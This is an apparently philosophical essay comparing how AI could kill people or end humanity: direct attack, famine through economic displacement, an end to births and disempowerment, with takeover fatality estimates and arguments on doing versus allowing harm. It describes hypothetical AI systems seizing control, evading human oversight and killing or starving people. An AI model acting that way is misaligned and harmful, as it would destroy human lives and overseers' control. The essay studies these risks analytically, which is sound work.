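# Killing people and ending humanity: how to weigh the ways AI could cause human extinction

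## The difference between killing people and ending humanity

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. Asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics could all conceivably cause it, and in recent years hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures have warned that artificial intelligence could too. Philosophers largely neglected the ethics of extinction until recently. Much of their writing since then deals with the complication that most events that would end humanity would also kill a great many people, which makes the two losses easy to confuse. Three imagined cases help to separate them.

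An AI system slips out of its makers' control and spreads a lethal pathogen. Within a week everyone on Earth is dead.

Now suppose that no machine attacks anyone, but companies run by AI systems find that farmland earns more under solar panels than under wheat. They buy up the land and the energy, food gets scarcer, and over about ten years people starve. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar scenario, in which robots have become the main producers and consumers in the world economy and pollution that poisons humans but not machines builds up in some regions. The world gives up agriculture, and within a few years most of the remaining humans are dead, though nobody set out to exterminate them.

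In the last case, births stop, perhaps because people have decided against having children or because something has made them sterile. Nobody dies early, and the last person dies of old age after a century or so.

Each case ends with no people left on Earth, but only the attack and the famine kill anyone, so humanity can end without killing. Killing on an enormous scale also might not end humanity. A plague that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors. The philosopher Émile Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist, so 80 million would be plenty, at least in numbers. If they recovered, humanity would have survived the worst killing in its history.

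Writers on extinction have no settled vocabulary for this distinction. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of "all or almost all humans". The term therefore includes the plague that kills 99% of people, even though humanity survives it, but excludes an end to births, which would end humanity. They deliberately set aside falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Here, *killing* means causing the deaths of living people, whether or not humanity ends and whether or not anyone intended it. *Elimination* means the permanent end of humanity by any route, including routes on which nobody kills anybody. The routes, called *pathways*, are direct killing, slow starvation and an end to births. Humans could also survive but permanently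 lose control over their future, a bad outcome that involves neither killing nor elimination and is usually called *disempowerment*.

"Humanity" also needs a definition. Biologists declare a species extinct when its last member has died. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, a forthcoming article, doubts that this captures what philosophers mean when they talk about human extinction. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild a population. She also imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, so that human bodies survive without complex language, art or science. The species has not died out in either case, yet many people would say that humanity was over. This report still uses the biological definition, because it gives a clear date for elimination, the death of the last *Homo sapiens*. By that definition, humanity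 still exists in both cases, although its elimination is unavoidable in the first and its condition is terrible in the second. An essay in Salon (2023) calls the permanent end of the species "terminal extinction" and reserves "final extinction" for the case in which the species also leaves no successors. This distinction matters here because AI systems might be those successors.

### Going extinct and being extinct

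Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, including any deaths and suffering involved, from *being extinct*, the state afterwards in which there are no humans. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. Someone may dread the pain of dying but care little about no longer existing, or may dread both.

Humanity takes a week to die out in the attack, about ten years in the famine and roughly a century when births stop, and the last process could be fairly gentle. The state of extinction that follows is the same in all three cases, except that it starts later when the process is slower.

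In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) points out that even if humanity does not go extinct, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will survive them, and Mogensen asks how much that matters.

Torres sorts the answers into three groups. Nearly everyone in all three agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will, but they disagree about what else to consider.

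People who hold an *equivalence view* think that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. They can regard the week-long attack as the worst catastrophe possible, since no other could kill a larger share of the people alive, but they would explain its badness entirely by the deaths and suffering. If births stopped because people freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered or died early as a result, they would find nothing bad in the outcome. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications.

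People who hold a *further-loss view* think that being extinct is a loss beyond the deaths and suffering. They disagree about what the further loss is. Some point to the happy lives that would never happen, others to the unfinished work of science or of building a just society, and others to the disappearance of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. They also disagree about how bad the loss is, and some think it is far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people. But they would all call an end to births bad even if it were voluntary and painless, whereas an equivalence theorist would not.

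*Pro-extinctionists* think that human extinction would be better than humanity's continued existence, for instance because of the suffering in human lives or what humans do to other animals. The label is a little misleading, because most pro-extinctionists accept that killing people is bad, and many reject any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people only to stop having children. There are exceptions at the fringe, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has advocated killing everyone with engineered pathogens. Pro-extinctionists also need not think that a world without humans would be good, only that it would be better than one in which humanity continues.

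Torres pictures the disagreement as a graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the badness of the situation up the side. Members of all three families would draw much the same rising line up to the last death. When deaths reach 100% of the population, the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, the further-loss theorist's jumps upwards, and the pro-extinctionist's falls. The graph suits the attack and the famine better than the end of births, where nobody dies early and there is little reason for the line to climb before the end.

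### The total view and person-affecting views

Torres groups verdicts about extinction into families. These verdicts often rest on an axiology, a more general theory of which outcomes are better than others. Two kinds of axiology come up often in this debate.

On the *total view*, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever. To compare two possible histories of the world, we give every person who ever lives a number for how well their life goes, above zero if the life is worth living and below zero if it is not, and add up the numbers. Ten people at level 5 make 50. The same ten people at 4.5, together with two extra people also at 4.5, make 54, so the second outcome is better even though each of the original ten is worse off. Extinction removes from the sum all the lives that would have come later, so someone who accepts the total view and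 expects those lives to be good will hold a further-loss view. If future lives were going to be bad on balance, the total view would favour extinction. How humans treat animals could also change the result if the sum includes animals' wellbeing, and Mogensen insists that the value of the future includes every being that matters morally.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses the example of a third child whom the author could have had but never did. That child does not exist, so on this view things have gone badly for nobody, and in general not being born harms nobody. Likewise, in the example with numbers, the smaller population is not the worse outcome, because the two extra people do not exist in it to be worse off. The larger population is worse for each of the original ten.

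Unlike someone who is never born, a person who dies exists and loses the years that would have followed. A person-affecting view can also count people who are not alive today. If an AI system killed everyone in 2060, its victims would include people born in the 2040s, and their deaths would be bad for them in the same way as anyone else's. The view would not count the people who would have been born in 2061 or later.

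Person-affecting views fit naturally with equivalence views, and the total view with further-loss views, but other combinations are possible. For example, someone who thinks the end of art or science is bad in itself holds a further-loss view that doesn't depend on adding up people's wellbeing.

Whichever theory one uses, "worse" means worse than some alternative, and it is easy to choose the wrong alternative to extinction. Mogensen compares the problem to one about individual deaths. Suppose a young person steps absent-mindedly off the kerb and a bus kills her. If the alternative is that the bus still hit her and she died of her injuries a few weeks later, then she lost very little by dying that day, which seems absurd. Similarly, if the alternative to extinction from an AI attack this week is extinction from a second attack next week, then humanity loses only seven days. Mogensen avoids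 this by comparing worlds that share the same past and differ in whether humans have died out by some chosen date. For the world where they have not, one asks how well the future could be expected to go from there, for however long it lasts, without assuming that humans die out the day after.

### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

So far we have asked how bad an outcome is, which is a separate question from how wrong an act is. If an asteroid killed everyone, that would be extremely bad, but nobody would have done anything wrong. If a company knowingly took a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone and everyone survived, many people would still say it had acted very wrongly.

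Philosophers disagree about how closely badness and wrongness are connected. Consequentialists hold that only the goodness of outcomes determines what people ought to do. Mogensen makes the weaker assumption that it has some bearing, and that other things may too. Roberts shows how much can depend on this with the example of an antinatalist, who objects to bringing new people into existence and ranks extinction above survival. If the better outcome always determines which choice is right, this ranking implies that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong, even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else's life worse. Roberts accepts this link between better outcomes and right choices only "for the moment".

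Other philosophers start by asking what makes it wrong to cause extinction. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) uses contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. According to *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019), Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick both argue that preventing the births of people with lives worth living is not part of what makes causing extinction wrong. This claim is about acts, so someone could accept it and still think that a world without those people would be worse. Getting from either judgement to the other would take a further argument.

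### The parts of the loss

Finneron-Burns's 2017 article lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. For comparing pathways, it is more useful to separate pain from death, since the two can vary independently. Killing everyone instantly and painlessly would deprive people of a vast number of years of life without causing suffering, while an end to births might shorten no one's life but still leave the last generation old and alone.

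The first part of the loss is the years of life that people alive when the end came would otherwise have had. The second is suffering, which includes hunger, physical pain, and the fear and grief of people who know what is happening. The third is the wrongs done to people. Killing someone is the obvious example, but sterilising people without their consent would be a wrong even if it shortened no lives, and so perhaps would gambling with their lives. Wrongs are not on Finneron-Burns's list because it lists possible explanations for them. The remaining parts are the people who are never born, and the projects and culture that the end cuts off.

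Lost years of life, suffering and wrongs done to the living are part of going extinct, while the absence of people who are never born is part of being extinct. The loss of projects and culture is partly both. For example, a composer who knows that nobody will be left to hear her symphony loses something while she is alive. No one would be there to feel any further loss after the last listener dies, and a person-affecting view would not count it.

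## What each pathway does to the people alive

A lethal pathogen could kill people alive today within days, while an end to births would let them grow old. The pathways also differ in how much warning people would get, but a warning is useful only to people who can still act on it. In several of the scenarios below, people lose the ability to act years before the last deaths.

### Direct killing

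Critch and Tsimerman classify their omnicide scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system itself. They count the whole catastrophe as intentional even if the intended killing was much narrower, as when a government attacks one enemy and the war kills nearly everyone. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering the bystanders who die in the attack.

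Three stories illustrate how states, institutions and individuals could each use AI to cause human extinction. In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to attack automatically when an enemy crosses a set line. Each counterattack crosses another line and triggers another attack. Leaders who want to back down would look weak at home, so the drones keep fighting while the populations behind them die. In the story about institutions, a robotics company in a war with governments releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine to bargain with. The negotiations fail, and most people die over the following months. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity to end rehearse their attack in a simulated world until they have fixed the steps where such a plan would normally fail.

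People would see the drone war coming because it builds up through smaller clashes, and in principle they could stop it at any of them. They would have no such chance with the pathogen, because the company develops it in secret. Once it has spread, people can only isolate themselves or try to make a vaccine in time.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy even for an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and some could adapt, so an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why no one would survive anywhere.

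Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in control of the world would not need to act quickly. It could force one part of the population to kill another, or get a few people to build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to finish. This answers the worry about remote survivors well, but it assumes that the AI's control is complete and lasting, which is the hard part to show. If the reply is right, people can save themselves only before they lose control, even though the deaths might come long afterwards.

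Critch and Tsimerman's story follows this pattern. Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept their rule and people who reject it. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives while the systems quietly build an economy that doesn't need them. Then the systems harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel. The survivors had time to notice, but they could no longer find out what was going on.

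### Starvation and loss of habitat

An AI system could also kill people without attacking them, by using up what they need to live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks this is the most likely cause of extinction after an AI takeover. He considers AI systems that expand industry until they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. People would die of heat or hunger, or because they had nowhere left to live. He gives no timetable but seems to have a fast process in mind, since he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month.

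Everyone would notice the oceans heating up. But in Greenblatt's scenario, AI systems have already taken effectively all power, so nobody could stop the heating unless those systems cared whether people lived. Slight concern would be enough, because he estimates that by delaying to spare people, the systems would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. They could even wreck the Earth's surface and keep people alive in a shelter.

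Critch and Tsimerman describe a famine that can happen without a sudden takeover. Farmland goes to solar panels because panels pay better. Robots have already become legal persons, and AI systems hold office in some countries. By the time food runs short, people are a minority of both customers and voters. They protest, and the machines quickly kill those who turn to violence. Everyone can see the famine coming, but by then people lack the money and votes to prevent it.

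### Losing the means to buy food

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people might lose their money and votes. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. The economy produces what people want largely because they earn wages and spend them. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, people will lose those wages and, without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, the ability to spend.

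Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two versions of this future. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off through investments or state payments while their share of the economy shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become more expensive even while entertainment is abundant. Supply chains that serve only people become unprofitable, and companies let them decay. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive.

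A process like this could take years or decades and still be hard to stop, partly because the early signs could be good. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

They also argue that noticing the problem might not be enough to fix it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like states funded by oil. Police and soldiers can refuse orders today, but machines might replace them. Paying everyone an income out of AI profits would keep people fed, but it would make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. In the past, systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they ran on human labour, but an automated system might keep running.

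Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see their livelihoods disappearing organise and fight back, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why opposition might fail but don't show how strong those reasons are, so the objection does make a smooth slide less likely. It doesn't show that the alternatives are safe, since Jedlička expects the reaction to AI to bring major social conflict, which also kills people.

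The last step, from poverty to extinction, seems the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues call extinction plausible because human flourishing takes substantial resources, but bare survival takes much less. Food for 8.2 billion people would take a small share of a hugely productive economy's output, and a few wealthy owners or one sympathetic government could keep a great many people alive. Everyone would starve only if every such owner and government failed to help or lost control of the resources.

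### An end to births

Torres imagines a superintelligent AI so persuasive that it convinces everyone that being born is always a harm, after which humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres thinks this is unlikely but not impossible. AI might also affect births less dramatically. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI romantic partners with limitless patience and affection, but they don't predict what would happen to birth rates, and a low birth rate is still far above zero.

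This pathway leaves the most time to change course. Everyone would know within a year or so that no babies were being born. If people had chosen to stop having children, some could start again for the next 40 or 50 years, while there were still women young enough to bear them. If everyone were sterile, researchers would have about as long to find a cure, and perhaps longer if they could use frozen embryos. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the loss of the ability to reproduce as a separate event from extinction, and note that connecting the two takes explicit assumptions about biology and technology. An AI system that had sterilised people on purpose might prevent a cure.

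An end to births could still make the final decades hard and indirectly shorten lives. Sixty years after the last birth, everyone would be at least sixty, and someone would have to grow the food and run the hospitals. Unless machines did this work, many of the last people would die sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Survival without power

Disempowerment need not kill anyone, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could stay prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues say disempowered people could at worst resemble cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. Their gentler comparison is with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. But disempowerment could also follow a violent takeover that killed billions of people, so its death toll could range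 from zero to nearly everyone.

A loss of control that people later reversed would not have been permanent, but while it was happening they might not know whether they could reverse it. Handing decisions to AI systems does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace those systems. But if people lose control gradually, there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm, especially if living standards are rising. Whatever the value of such a future in itself, the people in it would remain exposed to a later decision to kill them.

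### How many people would die in an AI takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. "Misaligned" here means that the systems seriously go against what their developers intended. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, not necessarily the most likely death toll. Everyone dies in the quarter of cases that end in extinction, and Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average in the rest, which gives 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or roughly 51%.

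He divides the deaths among three causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | About a 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people in expectation | About 15% |
| AI systems that actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent to them | About an 8% chance of many deaths | About 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and killing to keep power | About 25% of people in expectation, if industrial expansion has not caused extinction | About 5%, on the same condition |

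The figures for industrial expansion rest on a series of guesses about how motivated AI systems would be to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motivation to do so. They might have picked it up in training, or they might later meet other powerful beings, such as aliens, who offer them something for sparing humanity. Even then, a small motivation might not be enough. Rival AI systems might be racing each other and unable to risk a delay, or a system might be impatient or never get round to it. He gives such problems about a 20% chance, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. Stronger motivations, or a lack of interest in rapid expansion, would raise the odds of survival a little more.

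A small motivation would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AI systems win. Greenblatt thinks less powerful systems would probably kill a higher fraction of people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise.

Greenblatt's estimates use unusual definitions of death and extinction. He counts a person as dead if an AI system changes them into an extremely different person without their informed consent, or does something to them that they would consider as bad as death. Rewiring everyone's brain to approve of AI rule would count as killing everyone. So would scanning people's brains and running them on computers, unless they agreed or would be fine with it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. It doesn't include cases where humanity makes an informed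 decision to die out or to become something very unlike humans. Under the biological definition, humanity would survive the rewiring but would go extinct if everyone agreed to live only as software.

"Takeover" here excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deal. Greenblatt's numbers therefore don't cover a purely economic displacement and can't be used to estimate how many people would go hungry in one.

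Levin expects the death toll to be near one extreme or the other. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of something in between. These numbers include futures without a takeover, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. This is consistent with his other numbers if the 29% and the 8% are the takeovers and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89%.

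One of Levin's reasons is that people faced with boiling oceans would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a motive to exterminate them. Levin also doubts that many AI systems would care enough about people to take over without violence, but not enough to mind killing billions of them by accident. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down the deaths in an epidemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Levin also points to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Finally, Levin thinks a rogue AI might act erratically or maliciously, as current systems sometimes seem to when they defy people, instead of carefully weighing the consequences.

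The argument about resistance seems the strongest of these, because it gives a reason to doubt that a third of humanity would die and the rest live on. But it is not decisive, since an AI system with overwhelming power could perhaps watch and restrain people with little effort, and then their resistance would give it little reason to kill them. In airliner accidents, usually either nearly everyone dies or nearly everyone survives, but nobody knows whether AI takeovers would follow the same pattern.

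Others think that nearly everyone would die. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system with no concern for people would destroy them while pursuing its own goals. Greenblatt agrees, but disagrees with them about whether AI systems would have any concern for people, and whether it would be the right kind. An AI might care about something that resembles people and prefer it to real people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines crude simulations of humans that praise the AI around the clock. The commenter puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little about keeping us around at no more than 10 to 15%, while Greenblatt puts it at 85%. Most of the disagreement about extinction comes from that difference.

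Some of the most pessimistic forecasts don't depend on a sudden takeover. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* writes that humanity could lose all power and go extinct, quickly or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not.

All of these numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover and there is no set of similar events from which to calculate a frequency. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. Breaking a guess into steps lets readers see exactly where they disagree, but multiplying several guesses together still gives a guess. Greenblatt and Levin agree that differences of this size shouldn't change most people's decisions much.

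### Why death is bad for the person who dies

A death toll doesn't measure how much each person lost by dying. The usual explanation of that loss is the *deprivation account*, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in his essay "Death". On this account, a death is bad for someone to the extent that it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had. We measure the loss by comparing the value of the person's whole life as it actually went with the value it would have had if they had not died then. If a woman dies at 40 and would otherwise have had 40 more good years, she loses the value of those years. If she would only have had a few more weeks of agony, her death may not be bad for her, and may even be good for her.

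Epicurus argued that being dead can't harm us, though dying may hurt. He reasoned that a person and their death never exist at the same time, so there is never anyone for death to harm. Deprivation theorists can answer that some things are bad for us even if we never feel their effects, such as a betrayal we never discover. Epicureans can point out that the betrayed person at least exists at the time, and ask when a dead person suffers the loss. One reply is that the loss doesn't have to happen at any particular moment, because deprivation theorists are comparing two whole lives, the one the person had and the longer one they would have had.

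This old dispute greatly affects how the pathways compare. Suppose an AI system killed everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning. On the deprivation account, this would be a terrible loss for billions of people, but a consistent Epicurean would have to say it was bad for none of them, and would much prefer it to a famine. Few people can accept that, and anyone who counts lost years of life as a harm is assuming that Epicurus was wrong.

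### Knowing that humanity is ending

Someone who dies in a surprise attack never learns that humanity is ending. In a famine, or after births stop, people could have years to think about it. Torres argues that this may cause suffering that other catastrophes usually do not, and calls this the *no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis*. In difficult times people comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. If they know that it is, they lose that comfort and may despair and panic. The theme is at least as old as Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator is left alone after a global pandemic.

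Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) offers the best-known thought experiments on the subject. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He first imagines that you will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth soon after you die. This would upset almost anyone, partly because people they love would die early. His *infertility scenario* removes that reason. Everyone has become sterile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, but nobody dies early.

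Scheffler thinks the news would still be devastating. He predicts widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*) and expects people to lose confidence that many of their activities have any point. A scientist might abandon work on a treatment that is fifty years away, but Scheffler thinks the loss would spread well beyond such cases. He concludes that the survival of other people, most of them strangers not yet born, may do more to make things matter to us now than any belief in our own life after death.

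This is a prediction about how people would feel, and nobody has the data to test it. The novel doesn't settle the question either. *If There Is No Afterlife, Does Anything Matter?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that the novel's main character is numb and indifferent before the infertility begins, stays just as numb afterwards, and recovers because he falls in love. *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* (Gray 2017) argues that both of Scheffler's scenarios might leave plenty of value and meaning in place. People would still have friends, music and dinner. Some people would almost certainly mind, but the effect could range from a background sadness to the collapse that Scheffler describes.

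David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. But he argues that the last generation might be so miserable that it could be justifiable to create some new people so that humanity dwindles in stages. He calls this *phased extinction*.

Knowing that humanity was ending would probably add less to people's suffering in a famine than it would if births stopped. A famine that killed 99% of people would feel much the same as one that killed everyone, until it became clear that there would be no survivors. If births stopped, people might live with that knowledge for most of their lives.

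### Counting life-years

A rough way to compare these losses is to count *life-years*, each of which is one year lived by one person. Suppose 8.2 billion people are alive and have 40 years left on average. If an AI system kills everyone at once, the loss is 8.2 billion × 40, or about 328 billion life-years.

Suppose instead that everyone starves, with the deaths spread evenly over ten years. People survive for five years on average and lose the other 35. Together they lose 8.2 billion × 35, or about 287 billion life-years, and live the remaining 41 billion in famine. (This assumes everyone has exactly 40 years left. In reality, some old people would die of other causes before the food ran out, so the loss would be slightly larger and the famine years slightly fewer.) If births end, the people alive lose no life-years directly, because they live out all 328 billion.

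By this count starvation is less bad than sudden death, which seems odd, since most people would rather die in their sleep than starve. The explanation is that the count ignores what the 41 billion famine years are like. Let *v* be the average wellbeing in an ordinary year and *w* the average in a famine year, on a scale where zero is no better or worse than not living. Then:

- Sudden death costs the living 328*v*, in billions.
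- Starvation costs them 328*v* − 41*w*.

If wellbeing is all that counts, starvation is therefore worse for the living than sudden death only if *w* is negative, meaning that the famine years are on average worse than not living at all. How good people's ordinary lives would have been makes no difference, because *v* appears in both lines.

An average over the famine years can hide how bad the last months are. Suppose an ordinary year is worth 1, and a typical person in the famine has 4.75 years of hardship worth 0.3 a year, then three months of dying at a rate of −5 a year. Their famine years add up to 1.425 − 1.25, or +0.175, so starvation comes out slightly better than sudden death. If the last three months are at −8 a year instead, the total is about −0.58 and starvation comes out worse. These figures are invented, and nobody knows which would be closer to the truth. The comparison depends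 on how terrible the last months are and on whether years of bearable life can make up for them.

The same method gives an estimate of the harm from the despair that Scheffler predicts. If knowing that humanity was ending made people's remaining years 10% worse on average, an end to births would cause them to lose the equivalent of about 33 billion ordinary years, a tenth of the loss from sudden death. It would be as bad for them as sudden death only if it made their lives, on average, no better than not living. There is no single figure for disempowerment, but if a takeover killed half of humanity at the start and spared the rest, the loss from the deaths alone would be about 164 billion life-years.

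These sums assume that nobody interrupts the process, so they overstate the expected losses from the slow pathways. If people ended the famine after five years, the surviving 4.1 billion would each have 35 years left instead of an average of 2.5, which would save about 133 billion life-years. A one-in-five chance of ending it then would save an expected 27 billion life-years or so. A sudden attack can't be interrupted once it has begun, but a slow process can also become impossible to stop, as in the economic scenarios.

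The sums also give a life-year the same value whoever loses it, so taking one year from each of 40 people counts the same as taking 40 years from one child. They leave out how people die, so we can't use them to judge whether starving people is as wrong as killing them. They also give no special weight to the end of humanity. Killing 99% of people at once would take about 325 billion life-years, and killing everyone would take 328 billion, so by this count the last 1% matters no more than any other 1%.

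## Whether it matters morally how the end comes about

A count of the life-years lost doesn't depend on whether an asteroid, a pathogen or a famine caused the deaths, but most people would want to know more than the count before judging what had happened. Killing someone seems worse than failing to save them, and killing on purpose seems worse than killing by accident. It also seems to matter whether the people who died had agreed to it. Philosophers have mostly tested these distinctions on cases involving one death or five, and it isn't obvious that they matter in the same way when everyone dies.

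### Doing harm and allowing it

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels used two cases to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels made the cases match in every other respect and expected readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that if most real killings are worse than most real failures to save someone, something other than the killing must explain the difference.

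The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the main replies. Shelly Kagan points out that one matched pair can't show that a factor never matters. Rachels's conclusion follows only if a factor that matters in one case matters in every case, as it would if each feature of an act added or subtracted a fixed amount. But factors may combine in other ways, just as a pinch of salt can improve a soup but makes no difference to sea water.

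Warren Quinn suggests why the bathtub case in particular might hide the moral difference between killing and letting die. He thinks killing someone takes stronger reasons to justify than letting them die. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so they can be equally bad. Similarly, Quinn says, the police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour.

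If Quinn is right, we should look at cases where there is some reason to do the act. Frances Kamm imagines a driver taking five people to hospital for anti-venom, a few hours before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. One healthy person is blocking the road, and the driver will arrive too late unless she runs him over. It seems clear that she may not run him over, although she may leave one person to die to rescue five others.

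Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped. Someone who fails to stop the sequence, or removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, only allows the harm. Quinn asks instead whether the person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. Both think the distinction matters because rights against interference are stronger than rights to be helped. Quinn argues that if other people were allowed to injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community and not to you.

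Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this at most supports giving some rights priority, and doesn't show why those should be rights against interference. Fiona Woollard tries to explain why. She argues that for your body and belongings to be really yours, other people must not intrude on them, which is why morality strictly limits doing harm. She adds that morality must not require you to keep putting them at other people's service, which is why it permits you to allow some harm. A review of her book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, argues that her account leaves out some clear cases of doing harm. Even if it does, the connection with ownership seems important, especially when people die because they have lost their land and food.

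### Starvation

On any of these accounts, an AI system that boils the oceans or poisons the fields does harm rather than allowing it, even if people starve slowly and no weapon is used. Similarly, someone who pumps the air out of a room kills the people inside, even though they die from a lack of air.

Refusing to help people is different from killing them. In one of Kagan's examples, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses and the younger man starves. The new king has behaved terribly, but he hasn't killed anyone. The same would be true of an AI system that had harmed nobody but declined to feed people whose crops had failed.

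Taking away something that is keeping others alive is harder to classify as killing or letting die. Jeff McMahan imagines learning that your accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save people in a remote village, which you never meant him to do. If you phone and stop him, you let the villagers die. In another case, someone jumps from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has set up, and an enemy pulls the net away. The enemy kills the jumper. McMahan concludes that removing protection counts as merely allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either depends on more help from you or hasn't started to work yet.

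By this test, AI systems do harm if they take away the food and land that people live on, because the systems provided neither the soil nor the climate. If they have been giving people free meals and then stop, they are withdrawing their own aid, which may be only allowing harm. But that depends on why people needed the meals. If the systems had taken the farms, fed people for ten years and then stopped, ending the meals would complete a harm that began when they took the farms.

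In the solar-panel famine that Critch and Tsimerman describe, nobody steals the farmland. Timothy Hall argues that when someone denies another person a resource, the main question is who has a right to it. If the landowners' rights are absolute, they are only declining to grow food on their own land. John Locke thought that people could claim parts of the natural world only if they left enough, and as good, for others. Under a principle like that, buying the last fields would not entitle anyone to let the rest of humanity starve. The machines in the story also kill protesters, which is doing harm whoever owns the land.

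Wording can sway judgements about such cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22% preferred the same plan when they described it as letting 400 people die. "The machines stopped supplying food" and "the machines took the food away" could likewise describe the same event. Kamm replies that wording can't explain the whole distinction. In her snake case, the five passengers and the man in the road all stand to lose their lives, yet running him over still seems wrong.

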